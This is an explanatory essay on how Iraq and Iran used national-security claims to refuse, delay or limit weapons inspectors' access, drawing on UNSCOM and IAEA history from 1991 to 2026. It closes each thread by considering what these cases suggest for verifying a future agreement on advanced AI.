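# Sensitive-site claims in weapons inspections: Iraq, Iran and the lessons for an AI agreement

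## What inspectors were entitled to see, and what a sensitive-site claim is

In a weapons inspection, outside officials visit a state to check that it does not hold weapons that it has given up or that international rules forbid it to have. A state makes a sensitive-site claim when it says that national security justifies refusing, delaying or limiting inspectors' access to a place.

Iraq made sensitive-site claims between 1991 and 2002 over ministries, security buildings and presidential compounds. Iran has made them over the Parchin military complex near Tehran, places it never declared as nuclear, and the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. The dispute over the bombed sites continues. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported on 19 November that Iran had not let inspectors back into them since the strikes. An agreement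 to limit advanced AI would probably face the same problem, because the data centres and laboratories that inspectors would want to see also hold military and commercial secrets.

Two inspectorates carried out most of the inspections in these cases. From 1991, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) was responsible for ridding Iraq of chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. UNMOVIC replaced it in 1999. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, handled nuclear matters. It verifies in countries around the world that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons, and its Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states, judges whether a country has kept its obligations. The UN Security Council can go further than either inspectorate, because its decisions under Chapter VII of the UN Charter bind every member state. The Council created UNSCOM and backed it directly.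 In the IAEA's case, the Board can report a country to the Council, which then decides whether to act.

### Four forms of the claim

The plainest form of sensitive-site claim is an outright refusal of access. In June 1996 Iraq blocked an UNSCOM team at a number of sites, saying they were related to its national security, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the activities of the Special Commission* (1996).

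Delay is softer than refusal because the state concedes that inspectors have a right to come, but not now. The Associated Press article *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) reports that Iran told the IAEA in November 2026 that talks on monitoring could not proceed while it was under threat of military attack. It also reports that Iran reaffirmed its "firm commitment" to resume its obligations once conditions allowed. Delay can have the same effect as refusal if anything inside the site can be moved. Iraq kept UNSCOM out of its Ministry of Agriculture for about three weeks in July 1992, and what the inspectors later found there was consistent with someone having removed items in the meantime, according to UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events*.

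A state may also let inspectors in but limit what they see, by covering equipment, closing rooms or barring cameras. The arrangement is called managed access when both sides agree on limits that protect unrelated secrets but still let inspectors answer their question. Covering a missile guidance unit doesn't hinder an inspector looking for uranium, but locking a room in the middle of the building might.

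The fourth form is an exemption for a whole class of sites. Iraq sought one for its presidential sites, eight compounds for which it obtained special inspection procedures in February 1998. An exemption does more damage than a single refusal because it lets a violator know in advance which places are safe.

### Why outsiders cannot judge the claim by its wording

A government with a lawful secret, such as the layout of an air defence headquarters, will object that inspectors would harm its security. A government hiding a weapons programme will give the same reason, because it is the most respectable one available. One site can also hold both kinds of secret, since a banned programme is likely to be on a military site, next to things the army is entitled to hide.

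A little arithmetic shows what follows. By Bayes' rule, an observer who hears the claim should update like this:

odds of a violation after the claim = odds before × P(claim | violation) ÷ P(claim | no violation)

Suppose, for illustration, that nine in ten violators would object to a visit, and that nine in ten innocent states with a military base would too. The fraction is then 1, and an objection should not change how much we suspect the state. If only three in ten innocent states would object, the fraction is 3, and an objection raises a suspicion of 20 percent to about 43 percent. The weight of a refusal therefore depends on how easily an innocent state could have agreed. Managed access protects a state's secrets, and it also makes a refusal more informative, because a state that turns down a visit designed to spare its secrets has fewer innocent explanations left.

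Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, wrote in *Disarmament Forum* (1999), a journal of the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), that reluctance to cooperate gives timely warning of possible non-compliance. Reluctance alone does not prove a violation. He also wrote that a successful visit can confirm only that nothing irregular appears to be going on at one location at one time. A clean result from a site that its owner had months to prepare is therefore weak evidence of compliance.

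### Iraq: rights imposed after a lost war

Inspectors in Iraq had rights about as broad as a legal text can make them, because Iraq had lost a war. After a US-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait, the UN Security Council set the terms of a formal ceasefire in *Resolution 687*, adopted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter on 3 April 1991. Iraq had to accept "unconditionally" the destruction or removal of its chemical and biological weapons and all ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, along with the related factories and laboratories. It also had to give up any nuclear weapons work, and to declare within fifteen days what it had and where. The ban on its exports would end only when the Council agreed that Iraq had done all of this.

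Iraq's declarations were the starting point for inspections, but Resolution 687 also let UNSCOM designate additional locations itself, including the places where the IAEA would look for nuclear work. This matters because a state that controls the list of inspectable places has no need to make sensitive-site claims. The Security Council required "urgent, on-site inspection" but did not specify how far inspectors could go once they reached a place.

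The UN Security Council closed that gap four months later, after Iraq had broken several of its obligations. *Resolution 707* (1991), adopted unanimously on 15 August, demanded "immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access" for both inspectorates to any areas, facilities, equipment, records and vehicles "which they wish to inspect". Inspectors did not have to give Iraq reasons for their choices. The Council also told Iraq to stop moving or destroying anything related to its weapons programmes, and to hand over at once whatever it had kept from inspectors. Neither resolution contained an exemption for national security.

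A third decision, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 715* (1991) of 11 October, extended these rights into the future by approving plans for long-term monitoring, under which UNSCOM continued to choose additional locations. Iraq objected on principle and considered the plans unlawful. According to the Security Council's record of the meeting, Iraq's representative called the monitoring plan "a new type of occupation" and warned other countries that they might be next. UNSCOM's chronology shows that Iraq accepted the plans only on 26 November 1993.

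UNSCOM gathered its entitlements into a single paragraph, the 24th, of its October 1996 report. They came from the three resolutions, from two later ones, and from letters between the UN and Iraq on the commission's status, which the United Nations (2000) printed in its *Treaty Series* with the dates 6 and 17 May 1991. As the United Nations report sets them out, UNSCOM's staff could:

- move anywhere in Iraq without restriction and without advance notice
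- enter any site or facility for inspection, unimpeded
- request, examine and copy any relevant record or data
- conduct interviews
- take relevant photographs from the ground or from the air

Iraq had to guarantee the inspectors' safety. The paragraph ends with a complaint that Iraq had infringed or denied many of these rights in the six months under review. ElBaradei observed in the UNIDIR journal that no verification system can be stricter than the legal instruments beneath it. The instruments for Iraq allowed very strict verification, but Iraq still kept inspectors outside, even though the Council repeated its demand in resolution 1060 that June.

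Iraq's security concerns entered the inspection arrangements through a joint statement in April 1994. Iraq promised to respect the inspectors' rights, and UNSCOM and the IAEA undertook to exercise those rights in a way that respected Iraq's "legitimate concerns regarding sovereignty, independence, security and dignity", in the words of UNSCOM's chronology. The statement did not reduce the right of access, but it gave Iraq a phrase to hold the inspectors to, and it left open which concerns were legitimate and who would decide.

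### Iran: rights written into treaties

Iran's legal position is different, since it lost no war to the states that inspect it and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty by choice. The treaty obliges each member without nuclear weapons to conclude a safeguards agreement, under which the state declares its nuclear material and the IAEA checks it. Iran's agreement took effect on 15 May 1974. *The Text of the Agreement Between Iran and the Agency* (IAEA, 1974) gives inspectors much narrower rights than UNSCOM had. The agreement covers nuclear material in peaceful activities, for the "exclusive purpose" of verifying that none of it goes to weapons. On routine inspections, the agency may visit only "strategic points" fixed beforehand. It gives one day to one week's notice for most visits, although it can make some unannounced. Iran may object to individual inspectors, whereas UNSCOM's monitoring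 plan obliged Iraq to accept any inspector the commission sent.

The agency can ask for a special inspection of a suspicious place off the agreed list when it considers Iran's information inadequate for its task. The two sides must then consult, and the agency gains access to additional places "in agreement with" the government. If they disagree, the question can go to the Board or to arbitrators. If the Board decides that some action by Iran is essential and urgent, it may call on Iran to take it without delay, even if a dispute procedure is under way.

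The agreement protects secrets in several ways. IAEA staff must protect confidential information. Iran can insist that they read especially sensitive design documents on its own premises instead of taking copies to Vienna. It may also withdraw nuclear material from safeguards for a non-weapon military use such as submarine propulsion. The arrangement it makes with the agency for this must not require the agency to approve the military activity or learn classified details of it. The provision closest to a general security exception is Article 76(d). If Iran concludes that "unusual circumstances require extended limitations on access", it and the agency must promptly work out how inspectors can still do their job, and the Director General reports the arrangement to the Board.

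Article 19 also gives the agreement some force when Iran refuses access. If inspectors cannot rule out diversion, the Board can report Iran, in practice to the Security Council, without finding that Iran has diverted anything. Before acting, the Board must give Iran every reasonable opportunity to reassure it.

The agreement's great weakness was that it relied on what states declared. In the UNIDIR journal, Rich Hooper, who had run the IAEA's reform programme, compared traditional safeguards to a financial audit, saying that inspectors could establish that a state's books were correct but not that they were complete. The US Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* recounts how inspectors in Iraq after the 1991 war uncovered a large covert nuclear weapons programme that the IAEA's annual visits to declared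 facilities had almost entirely missed.

The remedy was the Additional Protocol, a further agreement whose model text the Board approved in 1997. The IAEA describes its principal aim as assurance about "both declared and possible undeclared activities". Visits under the protocol are called complementary access, and three articles of the model text, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), set most of the rules for them.

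Under Article 4, the agency normally gives at least 24 hours' written notice with its reasons, or two hours for a place on a site it is already inspecting. When it has a question about a state's declarations, it must give the state a chance to answer before drawing any conclusion. It must also do this before asking for access, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit.

Article 5 sets out where inspectors may go. A state must admit them to "any place" on the grounds of a declared nuclear facility and cannot offer an alternative. The agency may also specify any other location in the country, including military bases, to take environmental samples, such as swabs or soil that may carry traces of uranium. If the state is "unable" to provide access to such a location, it must make "every reasonable effort" to satisfy the agency without delay, at adjacent locations or by other means.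 The article does not define "unable". Iran used the word in January 2020 about two locations the agency had specified, then explained in writing that it did not recognise allegations about past activities, which is a legal objection rather than an obstacle to entry. The IAEA's *NPT safeguards agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2020) reports that the agency replied by reminding Iran of its duty to make every reasonable effort and noting that Iran had offered no other means.

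Article 7 lets a state request managed access for three reasons: to stop the spread of information useful for building weapons, to keep the place safe and physically secure, or to protect trade secrets and other commercial information. National security as such is not a listed ground. The arrangements may not stop the agency from doing what it needs to do to give credible assurance that the location holds no undeclared nuclear material or activity. Read strictly, the article gives an army no general right to hide its conventional secrets from inspectors. In practice, inspectors have been more accommodating. In a note carried in December 2014 by Iran's state news agency, IRNA, Iran reminded the IAEA that it had agreed to take Iranian "security concerns" into account, including through managed access. As in Iraq twenty years earlier, the accommodation came from a political statement and not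 from the legal text.

The Protocol's provisions help only while a state applies them, and Iran has done so for only two periods. It signed the Protocol in December 2003 and applied it voluntarily until February 2006, according to the IAEA. In several resolutions from 2006 to 2010, the Security Council required Iran to ratify the Protocol and cooperate fully with the IAEA's investigation, but Iran did not comply with most of their provisions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019). Iran applied the Protocol again, provisionally, from 16 January 2016, when the JCPOA took effect. In that 2015 deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran stopped applying the Protocol in February 2021. Iran has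 never ratified it.

The 1974 agreement remains in force as long as Iran stays in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA's current head, Rafael Grossi, could therefore call access "Iran's legal obligation" when he pressed for it in October 2026, as Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reported.

### What an access dispute asks of an inspectorate

Whatever its legal basis, an inspectorate that meets a sensitive-site claim must immediately freeze the site, which means stopping all movement into, out of and within it until inspectors have entered. While the site is under watch, the inspectorate must negotiate modalities, the step-by-step procedure for entry, and keep a concession over one building from becoming an exemption for all buildings like it. Once inside, perhaps years late, it must look for evidence in a place that the state may have cleaned, rebuilt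 or demolished. If the state never declared the place, the inspectorate must also justify its interest, sometimes with intelligence it would rather not reveal. It has to weigh the reason the state gives, which in wartime may be partly true, and it needs a deadline, or somebody with the authority to set one. If the deadline passes without access, it must decide what the refusal proves and report that judgement to the Board or the Council.

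## Guarding a site while entry is refused: Baghdad, 1991 and 1992

When a state refuses inspectors entry to a site, they need to keep evidence from being removed before they get in, or the eventual visit will be worth little. In Iraq, UNSCOM and the IAEA tried to do this by posting people at the exits, watching from the air and demanding that nothing be moved.

The demand had little legal basis at first. The Security Council did not ban Iraq from moving weapons material until Resolution 707 in August 1991. The procedure of June 1996 specifically required Iraq to freeze a site while inspectors waited outside, and in 2002 Resolution 1441 gave inspectors the right to freeze a site themselves.

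Aerial surveillance also took time to arrive. UNSCOM began high-altitude U-2 flights in August 1991 and helicopter surveillance in June 1992, according to its report to the Security Council, sent with the *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (Türk and van Walsum, 1999). By June 1993 the U-2 had flown 141 missions and the helicopters had covered 236 targets, according to the United Nations' *Fifth report of the Executive Chairman of the Special Commission* (1993). Aircraft can follow a truck but cannot detect a file carried out in a briefcase. They also need the state's tolerance. In February 1993 Iraq threatened to shoot down a helicopter that was watching a site during an inspection unless it left the area.

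### June 1991: equipment leaves by the back

Before UNSCOM had any aircraft, a handful of people guarded sites. As the first IAEA team was leaving Iraq, US satellite photographs showed Iraqis digging up large objects they had buried beside Tuwaitha, the country's main nuclear research site. In June 1991 the IAEA sent a second team to demand access to the objects. David Kay, an American IAEA official and one of the team's leaders, described what happened in a UN oral history, *Interview with David Kay* (Kay and Sutterlin, 2000).

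At the time, the IAEA normally gave the host at least a day's notice of each visit, and the Iraqis used the notice to stay ahead of the inspectors. They drove the team to the wrong place, until an inspector took out a GPS receiver. They refused entry to a military camp because the team had not given 24 hours' warning. When the equipment turned up at another camp across the road, they refused entry there too, because the team had not asked to visit it. From the gate, the inspectors could hear the Iraqis moving things. Kay and two colleagues drove along the fence, climbed onto the roof of their Land Rover and took photographs. Iraq then offered access to the camp it had refused earlier.

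Kay concluded that a team that announced its destination the day before was unlikely to find anything. By then he had only five or six people left, because Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA, had recalled the others. He drove to another base without saying where he was going. The commander would not let him in, but allowed three inspectors to climb a water tower inside the fence. Their videotape shows dust clouds rising behind the base after ninety seconds. Analysts of the satellite photographs had told Kay that every exit was at the front, but they had missed a small emergency exit. Even if he had known about it, he had too few people to surround the base.

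Kay sent three inspectors around by road. Iraqi soldiers fired shots to keep them back, but they photographed a convoy of more than 85 vehicles carrying calutrons, enormous electromagnets for enriching uranium. Kay thought a U-2 surveillance plane would have made the job much easier.

The team failed to keep the equipment in place but proved that it existed, largely because calutrons are too big to move unnoticed. Inspectors later seized and destroyed the calutrons, according to the United Nations chronology of UNSCOM's work. A UN mission to Baghdad also secured an Iraqi promise, reported on 5 July, that inspectors could stop and search moving vehicles.

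The confrontation also had a worse consequence in late June, when a high-level Iraqi committee decided to destroy some of the country's hidden weapons in secret. Iraq later said it had kept no written or visual record of the destruction. More than seven years later, in the report that Türk and van Walsum circulated, UNSCOM presumed that Iraq's early experience of inspections had prompted the decision. UNSCOM was still trying to establish what Iraq had destroyed.

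### September 1991: four days in a car park

Kay returned to Baghdad in September with a team of 44, this time to look for documents. Less than a week before the search, Iraq's ambassador to the IAEA had told the agency's annual conference that Iraq had no nuclear weapons programme. According to a summary by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies (CNS) in California, David Albright and Mark Hibbs wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the inspectors found the programme's archives at its Baghdad headquarters.

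The inspectors searched two buildings over two days. On Monday 23 September they found documents in the first, and Iraqi officials detained them and took the documents away. The officials returned many of the documents during the night, but the team found that important pieces were missing. On Tuesday the team moved to the Iraqi Atomic Energy Commission and began copying what it found there. The Iraqis ordered the inspectors out and demanded all their film, videotape and documents, but Kay refused.

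Some 60 armed men then surrounded the team's six cars and bus outside the building, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Deploys Missiles as Iraq Again Detains U.N. Inspectors* (1991) reported. By three the next morning, the inspectors had been in their vehicles for more than 14 hours. They had water, US combat rations and a satellite telephone, which Kay used to brief UN offices and news organisations.

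Iraq made two arguments for getting the papers back. Its UN ambassador, Abdul Amir Anbari, said that they were merely personnel records, and the United Nations' *Letter dated 24 September 1991 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq* (1991) records Iraq's complaint that the team had exceeded its mandate by copying the files of industrial and metallurgical staff. Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, said that Kay wanted the documents "for CIA purposes". The first argument was weak even if the papers were only personnel records, because a list of who works in a secret weapons programme is evidence about the programme. The Security Council's president rejected it the same day, restating that UNSCOM alone decided which documents were subject to inspection.

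The spying charge lasted longer, and the inspectors had contributed to it. According to the Los Angeles Times (1992), they also telephoned their findings to the US State Department during the standoff, and the UN later apologised for this.

Iraq held the team for four days before agreeing on Friday 27 September to let it leave with the documents, Stars and Stripes (1991) reported. The United Nations chronology attributes Iraq's agreement to a statement by the Council's president that threatened enforcement action by its members. The United States had meanwhile ordered two battalions of Patriot air defence missiles to Saudi Arabia, a step that Pentagon officials said cleared the way for more warplanes.

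In its next inspection report, published by the United Nations, the IAEA wrote that a letter from Iraq had confirmed that the September documents were valid. The inspectors believed that Iraq had done calculations and experiments on a basic weapon, including work on detonation and explosive lenses, but did not yet have a working design. Iraq had previously claimed that it built its Al-Athir site only for materials research, but it now conceded that it had built the site for other purposes too.

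### July 1992: three weeks outside the Ministry of Agriculture

The next long standoff began on Sunday 5 July 1992. UNSCOM had what it considered reliable information that a building in Baghdad held archives on banned weapons, in particular the missile programme. A team led by Karen Jansen, a US Army major, arrived to search the building and found that it was the Ministry of Agriculture. Iraq refused to let them in. UN headquarters had instructed Jansen to keep watch while others negotiated, so the team parked its jeeps outside.

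Iraq called the attempted search "provocative and designed to humiliate the Iraqi government", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *UN INSPECTORS IN STANDOFF AT IRAQ MINISTRY* (1992). Iraq's official news agency added that the ceasefire resolution did not authorise inspection of departments "handling well-known civilian matters". Iraq based this sensitive-site claim on dignity and sovereignty more than on military secrets. Resolution 707 rightly made no exception for civilian ministries, since a government can store a missile archive in a civilian building.

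The Security Council declared on Monday 6 July that the refusal was a "material and unacceptable breach" of Resolution 687, but Iraq still refused entry. Four days later, a British minister told Parliament that the Council had reminded Iraq of its duty to give immediate and unrestricted access, and that an UNSCOM envoy was in Baghdad (Hansard, 1992).

On 11 July Jansen and four of her colleagues left Iraq amid protests against the UN and the United States, while twelve inspectors stayed outside the ministry, according to The Independent's *Out of Iraq* (1992). The Independent's *Iraq offer on UN inspectors* (1992) reported that on 19 July, at the start of the third week of the watch, Aziz again refused the team entry but told Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who headed UNSCOM, that "experts from impartial countries" could enter. Iraq had earlier denied that anyone could search a civilian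 ministry, and was now disputing who should do it.

Around 22 July a man attacked the inspectors with a skewer, and the Iraqi guards did not intervene. UNSCOM withdrew the inspectors after an 18-day vigil, according to The Independent's *Iraqi attack leads to UN pull-back*. The White House said it was not ruling out military force, and Ekeus warned of "tragic and serious consequences". Aziz replied on 23 July that threats would change nothing, according to The Independent's *Iraq scorns UN 'threats'* (1992).

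Iraq settled three days later, on Sunday 26 July. The agreement, described in the Los Angeles Times' *U.N.-Iraq Accord Ends Threat of Allied Strike*, admitted six new inspectors from Germany, Finland, Sweden, Switzerland and Russia. They would pick out documents in the ministry and send them to a second site, where other experts, apparently including two Americans, would read them. The inspectors would not enter the minister's private office, because Iraq considered that degrading. This was a large concession because the inspectors were looking for documents, which can be stored in very little space.

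Ekeus was due to accompany the team into the building on Tuesday 28 July. By then, nobody from UNSCOM had stood at the doors for about six days, since the withdrawal. The search ended on 29 July and found no evidence directly related to banned weapons. The team's leader, Achim Biermann of Germany, said that relevant material could have left the building beforehand, and Iraq's official press celebrated a victory, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *UN INSPECTORS COME UP EMPTY* (1992).

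One account, an article in *Jane's Intelligence Review* summarised in CNS's *Iraqi Missile Abstracts*, credited UNSCOM with significant missile finds in "the ministry and other buildings" that August. A separate missile team visited eight sites in August and learned a good deal, so the article probably treated two inspections as one.

### Inside with the papers, or outside with a view of the door

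Iraq gave way in both Baghdad standoffs under a threat of force, but UNSCOM and the IAEA got proof of a weapons programme from the first and nothing from the second. The most obvious difference is that in September 1991 the inspectors had already found the documents and were holding them when the confrontation began. Each day they spent in the car park put pressure on Iraq, because its guards would have had to use force on 44 people who were talking to the world's press to recover the papers. In July 1992 the inspectors were still outside, and the delay gave Iraq time to move or destroy any evidence.

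The comparison is imperfect because the nuclear papers certainly existed and the agricultural archive may not have. The September mission offers a better test. Iraqi officials held some papers for one night and returned them incomplete, while the inspectors left the car park with the papers they had refused to surrender. Iraq had controlled the ministry for more than three weeks, so it had far more time to tamper with any documents there.

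Guards at the exits could have done only so much about this. They could see a tank transporter leave, as the observers on the water tower did, and after July 1991 Iraq had promised that they could search vehicles. Searching every civil servant who walked out of a ministry would have been much harder, and nobody outside could see a clerk burning files in the basement. The vigil made it riskier to remove a large archive by lorry, at least until the attack ended the vigil.

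### What an empty building can show

According to the United Nations chronology, UNSCOM concluded that evidence from the ministry was "consistent with the removal of items" while Iraq was keeping the team out. Inspectors on the scene thought that someone had taken material away in a hurry. But a senior UN inspection official, speaking anonymously in The Christian Science Monitor's *Iraq-UN Standoff*, said that such material had probably never been in the building. He described the confrontation as almost an accident. UNSCOM had earlier searched the heavy industry ministry without hindrance by keeping a low profile. He said the team might have come without its usual vans, ambulances and satellite equipment if it had known that this building was also a ministry.

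His account deserves some weight. Inspectors who did not know that their target was a ministry are unlikely to have had a detailed tip about what was inside, and the deal over the minister's office fits a government that cared a great deal about appearances. But he offered the account as a personal belief, and the signs of hurried removal still need explaining. One innocent explanation is that officials who expect foreign soldiers to go through their cabinets will clear out ordinary confidential papers too. "Consistent with removal" does not establish what left the building, or whether any of it concerned weapons.

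Some invented numbers illustrate how much less a failed search could reveal after the delay. Suppose the tip gave a 60 percent chance that the archive was in the ministry on 5 July, and that a search finds an archive nine times in ten if it is there. If the team had searched that day and found nothing, the chance that the archive had been there would have fallen to about 13 percent. Now suppose that Iraq, given three weeks, would remove a real archive nine times in ten. Finding nothing on 29 July would then lower the chance that the archive had been there on 5 July only to about 58 percent.

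The late search therefore could not establish whether Iraq had hidden an archive. It could show only that the rooms the inspectors entered held none on the days they looked. The only violation UNSCOM could prove was the refusal of entry, which the Council had condemned on the second day, before the inspectors knew what was in the building.

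## Agreeing rules for entering sensitive sites: Iraq, 1996

By the summer of 1995 UNSCOM had almost concluded that Iraq had met every disarmament requirement except the one on biological weapons, according to a declassified US Department of Defense assessment, *Why did UNSCOM Executive Director Ekeus agree to the sensitive site modalities?* On 8 August, Lieutenant-General Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Twelve days later UNSCOM took possession of a large quantity of weapons documents and materials at a chicken farm in Haidar, where Iraq said Kamel had been hiding them. Iraq admitted that month that it had been withholding important information since 1991.

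Iraq blamed Kamel alone and said the government had learned of the farm only a day earlier, from a girlfriend of his. In August 1996 it admitted that this was false. According to UNSCOM's October 1996 report, the government had told its representative to mislead the inspectors to keep them from investigating the security services' role. The farm's manager had meanwhile told UNSCOM that he reported the boxes to the Special Security Organization ten days before the handover.

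Until then, UNSCOM had mainly compared what Iraq had imported or made with what it had used or destroyed, and looked for a gap. But Iraq had destroyed weapons secretly in 1991, mostly without records, so UNSCOM could not complete the comparison. From early 1996 it therefore also investigated the people who had moved and hidden things, to find out whether Iraq had now given up everything it had kept back and whether the system for hiding it was still running.

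The search led to the Special Republican Guard, whose officers had looked after the chicken farm documents. The Washington Institute, an American think-tank, pointed out that the same force protected the regime. Its buildings could therefore hold both lawful secrets and banned ones.

### Blocked gates in March and June 1996

The first of these searches ran from 8 to 17 March 1996. On the first day Iraq kept the team out of a building for more than 17 hours, while Rolf Ekéus and Tariq Aziz talked repeatedly by telephone. Ekéus improvised rules for entering that one building. On 11 March Iraq held the team outside another site for 12 hours, and on 14 March it delayed them for about three hours at each of two sites. The last delay, on 15 March, lasted four hours and ended only when the inspectors made clear that they were ready to leave.

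Aziz told the Security Council that the delays were due to the special nature of the sites and lasted no longer than "practical factors" required, according to *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*, from the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation into the Iraq war. Practical factors might explain a three-hour delay, but they are a less believable explanation for a 17-hour one. The team visited 14 sites and met significant delays at a third of them. UNSCOM wrote in its April report that the delays reduced its confidence that it could tell whether banned items had been at the sites when the inspectors arrived.

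In June UNSCOM sent its next search team, UNSCOM 150, to six sites associated mainly with the Republican Guard and the Special Republican Guard. Iraq refused entry to four of them. After the first refusals, on 11 and 12 June, the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1060, calling the refusals "a clear violation" and repeating its 1991 demand for unrestricted access.

The United Nations' *3672nd Meeting* (1996), the record of the debate, shows how divided the Council was when it voted. Germany's representative objected that Iraq was trying to define a category of sites that nobody could inspect. Madeleine Albright, for the United States, also said an "entire category of suspect sites" was being closed to inspectors, and warned that the Council might have to find Iraq in material breach, the phrase the Council had used over the Ministry of Agriculture in 1992. Russia's Sergey Lavrov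 was pleased that the Council had resisted threatening language, and China wanted Iraq's legitimate security concerns respected. The sponsors had also dropped a paragraph recalling that Resolution 687 had established the ceasefire. Iraq had backed down under threat of force in 1991 and 1992, but this time the Council made no threat, and Iraq refused the team entry again the next day.

On 14 June Iraq extended its sensitive-site claim to the air. UNSCOM's inspectors had been waiting outside two military sites south-west of Baghdad since two o'clock the previous afternoon, and they needed a helicopter to watch the parts of the sites that they could not see from the ground. Iraq had received the flight plan on 13 June without objecting. The chief inspector's log, attached to Ekéus's *Letter dated 11 July 1996 from the Executive Chairman* (1996), describes what happened:

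- At 8.33 the Iraqi pilot on board refused to let the helicopter fly over the first site because it was a sensitive military installation. Seven minutes later he refused the second as well.
- Soon after nine, inspectors on the ground saw Iraqi soldiers manning an anti-aircraft gun in the helicopter's path. The helicopter turned back at 9.24.
- At 10.50 Iraq agreed to a flight over the second site, without photographs. The helicopter got there at 12.38, more than 22 hours after Iraq had first blocked the gate.
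- Soldiers manned the guns at the first site again, and the helicopter never flew over it.

Iraqi representatives first said that soldiers manned the guns around the clock, and later that this was a training exercise. The director of Iraq's monitoring office cited a security alert. The soldiers began to leave the guns at about the time the helicopter flew home.

### The talks of 19–22 June

The Council sent Ekéus to Baghdad to secure access. As Ekéus (1996) reported in *Lettre datée du 24 juin 1996*, Aziz told him there was a crisis of confidence and Iraq needed guarantees of its sovereignty and security before it would let inspectors into ministries, state security sites and certain military installations. On 21 June Aziz rejected the wording of Ekéus's draft of a joint statement. Ekéus wrote another version that evening, and the two men signed it the next day after small changes.

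In the statement, Iraq promised UNSCOM and the IAEA the immediate and unrestricted access that the Council had demanded. In return, UNSCOM promised to respect Iraq's "legitimate security concerns". Ekéus issued the special procedure in a separate document, on his own authority, having told Aziz that it would apply to a very limited number of sites. Both sides could claim success, because Iraq had promised immediate access in the statement but the inspectors had agreed to wait in practice. Ekéus told a news conference, "I am convinced there is no standoff after these talks" (Reuters, *Iraq agrees to grant United Nations arms experts immediate access*, 1996).

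### The procedure, step by step

UNSCOM's reports on later inspections show how the modalities worked at the gate:

1. UNSCOM's chairman chose the site, and the team arrived without notice.
2. Iraq declared the site sensitive.
3. Iraq froze the site at once, so that nobody moved vehicles or papers inside it. UNSCOM watched the exits from the ground and, if Iraq allowed it, from a helicopter.
4. The team waited outside for a high-level Iraqi representative.
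5. Four inspectors went in.

Iraq alone decided which sites were sensitive. It applied the label to the sites of five organisations: the General Intelligence Service, the General Security Service, the Special Security Organization, the Special Republican Guard and the Republican Guard. These included an elite part of the army, so the number of sites could hardly be "very limited". They also included the forces whose role in the concealment UNSCOM was investigating.

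Iraq was also responsible for the freeze. Richard Butler, who succeeded Ekéus in July 1997, called it one of the "clear conditions" of the arrangement, in remarks quoted by the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group. The inspectors could watch for violations but could not enforce the freeze.

The weakest step was the wait for the official, which does not seem to have had a fixed time limit. When the two sides revised the rules in December 1997, Iraq agreed only to take steps to "significantly reduce the delay in entry".

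No more than four inspectors could enter a sensitive site. The United Nations' *Letter dated 17 December 1997 from the Executive Chairman* (1997) refers to "the current limit of four persons". The word "limit" suggests that four was the maximum, not the size of an advance party whose findings decided when the others could enter. Butler was asking for entry teams in proportion to the size and complexity of a site, which he would hardly have needed if the full team could follow the first four by right. Four people can search a villa reasonably well, but at a large barracks or an intelligence headquarters they would have to choose a few rooms to look at, and they also had to check whether the freeze had held.

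### A short delay for certain entry

Ekéus defended the bargain in a statement to the Iraq Inquiry in 2011. The modalities, he wrote, "implied some delay of access but without compromising control of the facility", because UNSCOM would watch the entrances and exits and fly helicopters overhead. In exchange, he wrote, UNSCOM was guaranteed inspections of the sites Iraq called sensitive, including presidential palaces. He recalled that every member of the Security Council except the United States and Britain welcomed the arrangement.

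Ekéus also argued in his June 1996 report that, without a deal, UNSCOM could lose the right to inspect any site where it suspected banned weapons. That would irreparably damage its usefulness, he wrote, while Iraq would become more isolated and the Council might take further measures. According to the US assessment, he believed he had no other way to make Iraq comply. The Council's handling of Resolution 1060 gave him good reason to think so. He also argued, according to the assessment, that UNSCOM had gained rights from the deal, such as taking samples of documents unrelated to banned weapons. These samples would have helped inspectors check whether papers that Iraq called irrelevant really were.

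The objection was that UNSCOM had conceded something the Council had never offered. Resolutions 687 and 707 contained no category of sensitive sites, but the deal created one, with its own rules and a limit on the number of inspectors. In a passage of his 2004 memoir quoted by the Iraq Inquiry, Hans Blix, who headed the IAEA at the time, wrote that the United States and some other Council members thought the deal limited the inspectors' rights. He added that this was "certainly how the Iraqis also saw the instruction".

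The critics were right about the texts, but Iraq was already using soldiers to enforce the category before Ekéus arrived in Baghdad. At least until the Council was prepared to threaten Iraq, he had to choose between a special procedure and no entry. The more serious problem is that he let Iraq apply the label without having to give a reason or give anything up. An innocent service would use it as readily as a guilty one, so inspectors learned almost nothing from its use. The deal was therefore useful only if Iraq kept to the freeze and its promise of entry.

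### The first test, in July

UNSCOM tested the promise of entry less than four weeks later. Nikita Smidovich, a Russian inspector, arrived in Baghdad in mid-July with 34 experts. Iraq let him into one site it considered crucial to its security. "The other site we were not even allowed to approach," he said (Barkho, 1996, *UN arms team at halt after Iraq bar*). On 16 July Iraqi officials stopped the team on a road that they said passed through a "presidential area" (The Independent, 1996). They blocked the team again on 18 July, and Ekéus ended the mission the next day.

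Iraq had found a way around the modalities, which set out how a team would enter a sensitive site but not what would happen if Iraq kept the team from reaching the gate. Iraq's UN ambassador called the case exceptional. Aziz told Ekéus that there had been confusion on both sides and offered to attend a visit in person. Ekéus accepted. An improvised team went to the site on 21 July, five days after the first refusal and outside UNSCOM's normal inspection procedures.

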